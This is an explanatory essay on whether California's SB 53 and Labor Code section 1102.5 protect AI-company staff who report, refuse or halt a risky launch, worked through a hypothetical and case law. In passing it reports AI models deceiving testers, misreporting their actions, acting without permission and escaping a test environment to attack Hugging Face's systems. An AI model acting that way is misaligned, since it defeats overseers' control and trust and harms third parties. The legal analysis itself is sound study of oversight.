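# Do whistleblower laws protect AI employees who refuse or halt work?

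## What is the difference between reporting, refusing and halting?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for certain acts, most often reporting wrongdoing at work. Lawyers call these acts protected activity, and they call dismissal, demotion or any other punishment for them retaliation. Most of these laws cover employees who report wrongdoing. Far fewer cover employees who refuse to take part in it, and very few cover those who stop other people's work.

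The difference between reporting, refusing and halting matters at the companies that train the most capable AI models, where staff see test results long before outsiders do and a few of them control the systems that train or release a model. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The signatories were asking for a right to speak, but an employee who refuses or halts work needs more legal protection than that.

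### One launch, four employees

A hypothetical case can show how reporting, refusing and halting differ. The company in it is a large frontier developer, a term from SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

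This company's framework says that it will deploy no model above a stated capability threshold until the model's safeguards pass a test. The commitment resembles a real one. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In the invented case the new model is above the threshold, its safeguards have not passed the test, and management orders the launch anyway. Four employees react:

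- An analyst tells the California Attorney General.
- An engineer whose task is to start the deployment declines to start it.
- A safety lead, whose approval the company's launch procedure requires, withholds it.
- An on-call engineer, on duty to deal with faults in running systems, stops the deployment job after a colleague has started it.

The analyst has made a disclosure, which means giving information about wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. The model still launches on schedule unless someone with power over the company, or within it, acts on that information.

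Refusing means declining to do a task oneself while leaving others free to do it. If an engineer refuses to start a deployment, management can give the task to a colleague, and the launch may happen no more than an hour late.

Halting means preventing or stopping work that others would otherwise do, as the safety lead and the on-call engineer both do. It takes three forms, and an employer objects to each for a different reason.

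Withholding a required approval is much like refusing, since the safety lead also declines to do something, but it blocks everyone because the company's own procedure forbids launching without that approval. How long the block lasts depends on who can overrule the safety lead. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation. In a company organised like that, a safety lead's block may last only until an executive overrules it.

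An on-call engineer who orders a stop acts with authority if the company's written instructions let on-call staff stop a deployment that looks unsafe. The engineer is using a power the employer granted, though perhaps in a situation the employer did not have in mind.

An engineer can use the same command to end a run with or without authority. An engineer without authority has the technical access to stop the job, but the instructions reserve that decision for someone else, or a manager has said to leave the job running. The company can then describe the punishment as discipline for misusing its systems.

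These acts differ in their effect on other people's work, not in the employee's motive. All four people in the example may hold the same opinion of the model, for the same reasons. The distinction can blur in practice. If only one engineer has the skill or the credentials to start a deployment, that engineer's refusal stops the launch just as a missing approval would.

### When the company itself calls a halt

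AI companies sometimes stop the release of their own models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story that day, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. The model also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe (summarised in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

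Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Management agreed, and the company cancelled the release. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had to defy an instruction to stop it.

Training has stopped in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions. The company had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own framework committed it to pausing development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first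 time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

Whistleblower law matters little in such cases, because the people worried about the model and those who could fire them want the same thing. If OpenAI's leadership had instead chosen to release GPT-6.1 Astra over the researchers' objections, a researcher who refused to work on the launch, or who blocked it, would have needed to know what the law allowed the company to do in response.

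### Why the employer may dismiss by default

Employment in California, as in nearly every US state, is "at will" by default, which favours the employer. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, either side may end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). McDonald (2017), an employment lawyer writing for employers, explains that California law defines "cause" for dismissal as a fair and honest reason that the employer applies in good faith. An at-will employer needs no such reason, so it does not have to persuade a jury that it acted fairly.

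Being right about the model therefore does not in itself protect any of the four employees. If the safeguards fail a week after launch, as the safety lead predicted, the company may still have dismissed the safety lead lawfully, because at-will employment does not require a good reason for dismissal. To be protected, an employee needs a specific rule that forbids dismissal for a particular reason.

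Such rules exist, and at-will status does not override them. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that relying on at-will status alone will not protect them against most claims of wrongful termination or retaliation. Employers and employees can also agree by contract to terms other than at-will employment. Most of the specific rules are statutes, but courts also recognise some claims that no statute creates. The Harvard law student Ben Gantt notes that an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that the dismissal offends a principle the law already upholds.

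By default, an employer may punish any act that no statute, contract or court-made rule protects. An engineer who refuses to start a deployment therefore needs some other protection if a law covers "disclosing" but doesn't mention refusing.

### What a retaliation claim must show

An employee who sues for retaliation must prove that they engaged in protected activity, that the employer punished them, and that the activity led to the punishment. Laws differ on how strong that causal link must be. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the protected activity was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer can still avoid liability by proving, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

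Someone in the analyst's position will usually find causation the hardest part to prove. The report to the Attorney General may plainly be protected, but a company that dismisses the analyst a month later will probably give a different reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a real dispute of this sort, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch that she considered risky. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

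The engineer who declined and the two employees who halted the launch face a different problem. Their employer may readily admit the causal link, for example that it dismissed the on-call engineer because the engineer stopped the job. The case then depends on whether the law counts that act as protected activity. If it does not, even clear proof of the company's motive will not help the employee.

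### Breach of law, or danger without one

Legal protection depends on an employee's reason for acting as well as the type of act. Laws use two kinds of reason, or triggers. A breach trigger covers employees who act because of a violation of law. A danger trigger covers those who act because of a serious danger, even if nobody is breaking a law.

Whistleblower laws more often cover reports of legal violations than reports of danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of legal violations but not reports of danger alone. New York's law is an exception among the states because it also covers dangers to public health and safety. In California, SB 53 added protection for some reports of danger, but only those made by employees whose job is to deal with the risk of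 critical safety incidents. US federal law usually requires a "substantial and specific danger". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used that phrase for decades, but it covers only government employees. A bill now before Congress would extend similar protection to people who work on AI.

Sayidali and colleagues show why the choice matters with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. The employee would have been warning of a grave danger but perhaps not of any violation of law, and it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them.

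Employees do not necessarily have to be right about a breach or a danger to be protected. SB 53, for instance, requires "reasonable cause to believe", which protects an employee who turns out to be wrong if a reasonable person could have believed the same. This standard is easier to meet for a breach, because the employee can compare the company's conduct with a written rule. To judge a danger, the employee has to estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The Institute for Law & AI considers such estimates extremely difficult in AI, where the risks are new and uncertain, and worries that a high threshold of harm will discourage people from coming forward.

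The example therefore needs two variants. In the first, the framework still contains the promise when management orders the launch. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the company breaks the law by breaking its promise and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. All four employees can point to a breach. Documents from real companies could be used for the comparison. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

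In variant two, the company amends the framework before the launch to remove the test. SB 53 permits this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Assume that it does so, follows any update procedure in the framework, and makes no misleading statement about the model's risks. The launch is now legal, so only a danger trigger can help the staff. They think the model is just as dangerous as in variant one, because it is the same model and its safeguards still have not passed the test.

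Companies do change such commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in a February 2026 update to its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

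The same conflict can arise during training if a company's framework requires it to pause a run once the model crosses a threshold, but management orders the run to continue after that happens. An analyst may report the order, an engineer may refuse to continue the run, a safety lead may withhold approval for the next stage, and an on-call engineer may end the run. Each may act while the company's promise to pause is in force or after the company has lawfully removed it.

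## What does California's SB 53 protect?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on AI companies and protects some of their employees. The duties are in the Business and Professions Code, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act ("the Act" below). Employees are protected under the Labor Code, mainly by section 1107.1. That section covers disclosures on only two subjects, and one of them is a breach of the Act.

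### The protected activity is disclosing

Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from having any rule, policy or contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain information, and from retaliating against a covered employee "for disclosing" it. Elsewhere in the section, employees may make "a disclosure", "make reports" to a hotline or "anonymously disclose" information to the company. The section, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, doesn't mention refusing a task, objecting to it or stopping work.

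A court would probably hold that SB 53 does not protect an employee who declines to start a deployment. Its whistleblower section names no protected activity other than disclosure, and the California Legislature described whistleblower protections in its findings as "key instruments to increase transparency". An employee's lawyer might argue for a broader reading, because courts must construe SB 53 liberally and its rule on the burden of proof refers to "activities protected by this section", a phrase that could include more than disclosure. If that argument failed, the employee would have to rely on other law, such as section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

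### Who may disclose, and to whom

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
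- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security could be said to address the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading would cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute expects that a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

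Contractors fall outside the definition, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Luskin (2025) writes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out two other well-informed groups, consultants and external auditors.

The definition of a covered employee best fits the staff a company is most likely to ask to approve or stop a launch. A safety lead who can veto a launch is a very clear example, but section 1107.1 protects what the lead tells people about the launch and does not protect the use of the veto.

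A covered employee may disclose to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports to that office. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and Luskin and the institute doubt whether it includes members of Congress.

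The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or breach that the section covers. The institute considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. Luskin is less comfortable with it, because the belief has to match a demanding definition of danger.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The first permitted subject is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Federal law has a similar phrase, but SB 53 covers only dangers that result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

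- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

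These limits exclude some serious dangers. If an employee expects a model to cause 40 deaths, the risk is too small to qualify. The institute warns that a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not qualify as a risk either. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

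The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the definition, because OpenAI's models had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack. But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An employee who had foreseen the attack would have faced a slightly different test, because section 1107.1 covers risks as well as harm that has already happened. The employee would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that one such attack could injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

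### What the Act requires of companies

The second subject staff may report is that the developer "has violated" the Act, so the Act's requirements determine what they can report. Its main requirement is that large frontier developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards based on those thresholds, and reviewing those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

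The Act's other main duties concern information:

- Before or at deployment, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on the model. A large one must include summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under its framework.
- Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.
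- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones may not make them about compliance with their frameworks either.

None of these duties forbids a company from training or deploying a dangerous model. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires it to stick to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

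The legislature could have drawn on stricter proposals. A 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals included a mandatory "kill switch" for certain AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy.

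A company may also change its framework, as variant two of the example assumes. It does not need the state's approval, and the Act sets no standard for the justification it must publish. The company has 30 days after the change to publish the amended framework, so it could apparently delete a safety test on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish three weeks later. The Act does not make clear whether a change takes effect before it is published. The company would also have to avoid misleading anyone in the transparency report it publishes at launch, while its website still showed the old promise to run the test.

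### The internal channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, a lower standard than the reasonable cause that section 1107.1 requires for protection from retaliation. The institute therefore sees a risk for employees who use the process properly but on weak grounds. The law doesn't forbid the company to try to identify them, and if it succeeds, they may have no claim under SB 53.

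The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the disclosure. This process does not require the company to delay a launch. If an analyst files a report the day before deployment, the first update may arrive a month after the model's release, and the directors may not see the report for three months. An executive who reads it earlier can choose to delay the launch, but has no legal duty to do so.

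Anonymity is also of little use to the other three employees in the example, because the company will know at once who declined to start a deployment, who withheld approval or whose account stopped the job.

### If the company retaliates

A covered employee can ask a court for a quick temporary order, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated section 1107.1. The judge must consider whether retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The order might reinstate a dismissed analyst, but it would not delay the model's release. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties for violations of the Act itself.

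Those penalties run up to $1 million per violation, whereas the institute puts the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000. A private lawsuit may cost the company more. The institute expects an employee who wins to recover damages, though Luskin notes that SB 53 itself mentions only attorney's fees, not damages or back pay.

### Which companies count as large

In January 2026, the institute named OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. It knew of one other company above the computing threshold, xAI, but did not class it as large. xAI probably counts as large now, because the revenue test includes affiliates. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes xAI as a subsidiary of SpaceX, which was then preparing the largest stock-market listing ever. SpaceX's revenue almost certainly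 exceeds $500 million.

Google, Meta and Anthropic also earn far more than that, so their status depends on computing power. The count includes the original training run and later training, such as reinforcement learning. By late 2026, all three have very likely passed 10²⁶ operations on at least one model. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the Act does not require developers to publish the figure. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered.

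### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken its framework. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

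An OpenAI employee who had reported the release as a breach might have been wrong about the framework. But the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity, which would help to show that the employee's belief was reasonable.

In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they received "just a smattering" of public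 material and some redacted messages. Investigators in that position would benefit from a report by someone inside the company.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed a retaliation suit in June 2026, saying that xAI fired him for pressing for safety measures on its chatbot Grok. The suit is unlikely to test section 1107.1 because xAI dismissed him in September 2025, and SB 53 took effect the following January. The Attorney General's first annual summary of reports from covered employees is not due until 2027.

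### The four employees under SB 53

The analyst who tells the Attorney General has the strongest case. In variant one, where the framework still contains the promise, the analyst can report a breach. The timing is a difficulty because section 1107.1 refers to a developer that "has violated" the Act, and before the launch the company has only ordered a violation. The analyst could answer that the order is already a failure to implement the framework. An analyst who isn't a covered employee would have to rely on section 1102.5.

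In variant two, the company has lawfully removed the promise. SB 53 then protects the analyst only if they are a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the launch creates a catastrophic danger. The failed test is evidence of such a danger, but it may not show that one incident could reach the threshold. Even a protected report may achieve little because, according to the institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

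SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for declining to start the deployment in either variant. If the engineer is a covered employee and tells a manager that the launch breaks the framework, section 1107.1 protects that statement. Similarly, an email from the safety lead explaining the missing approval may be a protected disclosure, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit the company from dismissing the safety lead for withholding approval.

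Section 1107.1 protects disclosures, and stopping a deployment isn't a disclosure, whether or not the on-call engineer had the authority to stop it. For the same reason, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for ending a training run that the framework required the company to pause, even though the company broke the Act by continuing the run and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

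## When does California's general whistleblower law protect a refusal?

SB 53 gives no clear protection to an engineer who declines to start a deployment, but it leaves California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in force. That law applies to employees in every industry and role, so the engineer does not have to be a "covered employee" under SB 53. It also contains a refusal clause, a provision that expressly protects employees who decline to take part in an activity.

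### Disclosing and refusing in the same section

*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) addresses disclosures in subdivision (b) and refusals in subdivision (c).

Under subdivision (b), an employer may not punish an employee for taking information to a public authority, to a manager above them, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

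Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation" of the same kinds of law. It doesn't mention what the employee believes.

A smaller difference is that subdivision (b) applies even before an employee has spoken, if the employer punishes them because it thinks they "may disclose" something. Subdivision (c) has no such wording for an employee whom the employer only expects to refuse.

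The refusal clause, subdivision (c), is newer than the reporting clause, subdivision (b). Liu (2023) recounts the history in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, an opinion for the California Supreme Court. The legislature enacted section 1102.5 in 1984 to protect employees who reported violations to the authorities. It added the refusal clause in 2003, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. A committee analysis of the 2003 bill referred to a "recent spate of false business reports". In 2013 the legislature extended the reporting clause to reports made inside a company and the refusal clause to local rules, but it added nothing about belief to the refusal clause.

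The clause works well for an accountant whose manager orders false entries in the books, because the accountant can identify the law and making the entries would plainly break it. An engineer at an AI company will seldom be so certain that an assigned task is illegal.

### Does the refuser have to be right?

Under the case law so far, California's general whistleblower law protects a refusal only if the refused act would actually have been illegal. The leading decision is the California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). Patrick Nejadian oversaw private septic systems for the county. After a wildfire destroyed homes, the county let owners rebuild without bringing their septic systems up to current standards. Nejadian believed this was illegal and declined to approve some of the projects, so his managers approved them. He later sued the county for retaliation. A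 jury awarded him almost $300,000 on this claim and a related one, but the appeal court overturned the verdict and ordered judgment for the county.

The court held that an employee who relies on subdivision (c) must name the specific activity and the specific law. A judge then decides whether the activity would actually violate that law. The claim goes to a jury only if the judge finds that it would, and the jury then considers whether the employee refused and whether the refusal contributed to the punishment. Subdivision (b) requires only a reasonable belief that there was a violation.

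Nejadian lost for two reasons that also matter for AI companies. First, he relied partly on the county's own guidelines for rebuilding after fires. The California Court of Appeal held that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so the clause does not protect a refusal to depart from them. Second, he relied on the plumbing code, which let the authorities grant the minimum necessary exceptions for buildings that a fire had destroyed. Nejadian had to prove that this power did not cover the approvals, and he had no evidence that it didn't.

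The state's model jury instructions follow the same approach. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), an employee who disclosed information must prove "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, while an employee who refused must prove that taking part "would result in" one. In refusal cases, the judge tells the jury that the court has already found the activity unlawful. The council's matching verdict form, *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2015, revised 2024), directs courts to omit the question about a violation in these cases because the jury does not decide it.

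The two subdivisions can treat the same employee very differently, as they did in *Aaron Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services* (Sanchez, 2022), decided by a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Killgore worked for SpecPro, a consulting firm preparing an environmental assessment of a helicopter landing site in Texas for the US Army Reserve. The Army's project leader told the team to leave out the helicopter training that had gone on there for more than a decade. Killgore told her and his own supervisor that the omission would break federal environmental law, and SpecPro fired him.

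The panel revived Killgore's claim under subdivision (b) because a jury could find his belief reasonable whether or not the assessment broke the law. It rejected his claim under subdivision (c) because he had never refused. He had objected, but he kept working on the document until his last day, and he testified that SpecPro fired him before he had a chance to refuse. An AI engineer who complains about a launch while continuing to prepare it would have the same difficulty under subdivision (c).

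Refusers can also win. *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (2015), a California Court of Appeal case, involved a cardiology nurse who repeatedly refused to run cardiac stress tests without a doctor present. California lets nurses do such work only under written "standardized procedures", which must include eleven items listed in state regulations. The nurse, Karen Nosal-Tabor, said the hospital's procedures were inadequate. The hospital insisted they were lawful and fired her, and the trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial.

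The appeal court compared the hospital's documents with the regulations and found no method for evaluating the nurses' competence, recording which nurses could do the tests, or conducting periodic reviews. It held that no reasonable juror could find that the documents complied, and it allowed her claims to go ahead. The hospital had pointed out that her supervisors, a union representative, an accreditation body and the state health department had all disagreed with her. This did not help the hospital, because the record did not explain how they had reached their conclusions.

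Nosal-Tabor could therefore rely on subdivision (c) even though almost everyone with authority had told her she was wrong. But she could check the documents against a list of legal requirements, and the missing items were easy to see.

The California Supreme Court could still read the refusal clause more broadly than the Court of Appeal did. Liu repeats the rule that courts interpret the Labor Code liberally, in favour of protecting employees. The Supreme Court relied on that rule when it held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. An employee's lawyer could argue that the same rule should protect refusers who make reasonable mistakes. But the legislature put a reasonable-belief standard into subdivision (b) and left it out of the refusal clause, subdivision (c), which suggests that the difference was deliberate. For now, an engineer in California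 who refuses because of an honest and reasonable mistake cannot rely on this clause for protection.

### From a published promise to a protected refusal

Even on that strict reading, there is a good argument that California law protects some refusals at large AI companies. It runs as follows:

1. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 created, requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own frontier AI framework.
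2. If a launch breaks the framework, it therefore violates a state statute.
3. Section 1102.5(c) protects employees who refuse to participate in an activity that would result in a violation of a state statute.
4. An engineer who declines to work on the launch is refusing to participate in such an activity, so the company may not punish the engineer for it.

No court is known to have ruled on this argument. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the cases above concern septic systems, helicopters and heart tests rather than AI.

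The second step seems sound. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 confirms that the bill penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that any employee, covered or not, may report such a failure under subdivision (b) as a violation of California law. Subdivision (c) also uses the word "violation", and there is no obvious reason to read it more narrowly.

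SB 53 also provides that its whistleblower section does not "impair or limit" section 1102.5, "including" the rights of employees outside the covered group to report violations. This wording preserves all of section 1102.5. A company might point out that the passage mentions reporting but not refusing, but "including" introduces reporting as an example.

A company would do better to argue that its framework is like the county's fire guidelines, an internal document that management may interpret or set aside. But the California Court of Appeal identified no statute that required the county to follow its guidelines, whereas SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its framework. An engineer who refuses would therefore need to cite SB 53 as well as the company's framework.

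The closest parallel is Nosal-Tabor's case, where the lawfulness of the work also depended on a document that state law required the employer to write. But the state specified what the hospital's document had to contain, whereas an AI company chooses most of the contents of its framework and so largely decides what its engineers may safely refuse to do.

The argument applies only to rules in the framework, so a launch checklist, a security policy or a set of on-call instructions has no special legal force unless the framework incorporates it. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies". If those policies were not part of its framework, breaking them would not by itself have violated SB 53, and an employee could not have relied on this argument to refuse.

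### Where the argument could fail

Whether the law protects a refusal depends heavily on how the company worded its promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's framework was ambiguous. An employee who reported the release could have relied on a reasonable reading of the framework, but one who refused to work on the release would have needed a judge to agree with that reading.

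The facts may be disputed as well. In a case about a plumbing code, the California Court of Appeal said that whether a violation exists is a purely legal question that needs "no findings of fact". That approach is harder to apply to AI, because experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or whether its safeguards work, and the court did not explain how a judge should settle such a disagreement. A promise to run a named test and publish a pass mark would be much safer to rely on than a promise to make a model "safe enough".

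Many commitments also leave the final judgement to management, as OpenAI's April 2025 framework does. If management decides that the safeguards are sufficient, the launch may comply with the framework even if every safety researcher disagrees. OpenAI's power to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release resembles the exception in the plumbing code. If a court followed Nejadian's case, the engineer would have to prove that the conditions for an adjustment were not met, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

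A company can break its framework even when the framework leaves the launch decision to the leadership's discretion. If the framework requires a written risk assessment before that decision and nobody has written one, the launch breaks the framework whatever the leadership thinks of the risk. Engineers will generally find it easier to prove that a required step was skipped than that the leadership used bad judgement.

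SB 53 allows 30 days for publishing an amendment, so an engineer could rely on a promise that is no longer in force. Suppose management deletes the safety test without telling staff, and the engineer finds the old promise still on the company's website and refuses to start the deployment. The company dismisses the engineer and then produces the amendment. If the amendment had already taken effect, the deployment broke no promise and subdivision (c) does not apply. Subdivision (b) would probably have protected the engineer for reporting the deployment instead, because it was reasonable to believe that the deployment broke the promise.

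The engineer could reply that a published framework binds the company until it publishes a new one. SB 53 doesn't settle this. If a court agreed with the engineer, companies would have to publish a change before acting on it, which would at least let employees know what they may refuse.

A framework must cover ten topics, but none of them is a rule for stopping a training run. A company that includes such a rule, as OpenAI has done, must follow it, so the whistleblower law could protect an engineer who refuses to continue a run that the framework requires the company to pause. If a framework covers only deployment, a dangerous training run does not breach it.

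*California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If a framework adopts that definition, an engineer who refuses to send an unfinished model to outside testers is not refusing to take part in a deployment.

At smaller frontier developers, the argument fails at the first step, because only large ones must write and follow a framework. A smaller company may publish one voluntarily, but SB 53 does not require the company to follow it. Its employees would need to base a refusal on another violation. For example, an engineer might refuse to help with a launch because the company has not published the required transparency report, or an employee might refuse to publish a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

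SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. If an engineer refused to deliver a model to a federal agency, the state duty might never have applied to that delivery.

### Does one engineer's task result in the violation?

The duty to comply with the framework falls on the company, and an engineer who starts a deployment has not personally promised to follow it. In this respect the engineer is in a weaker position than Nosal-Tabor, because the Board of Registered Nursing had warned her that nurses who ran the tests without proper procedures could face discipline themselves.

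The wording of subdivision (c) helps the engineer. The subdivision protects an employee who refuses to participate in an activity that would result in a violation, and it does not require the violation to be the employee's own. If the activity is the launch, the engineer only has to show that starting the deployment is part of it.

The Judicial Council of California words its model jury instruction slightly differently from the statute, asking whether the employee's "participation in" the activity would result in a violation. A company could use this wording to argue that the violation came from management's decision, or that a colleague would have started the deployment anyway. The second argument would defeat the purpose of the clause, since almost any employee who refuses can be replaced. The California Court of Appeal kept closer to the statute and asked whether "the identified activity"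 would violate the law.

Killgore's case gives the engineer a little more support. The Army Reserve had the legal duty to assess environmental effects, and Killgore was only a consultant who helped prepare the document. The panel rejected his refusal claim because he had not refused. It did not treat his lack of that legal duty as a reason to reject the claim.

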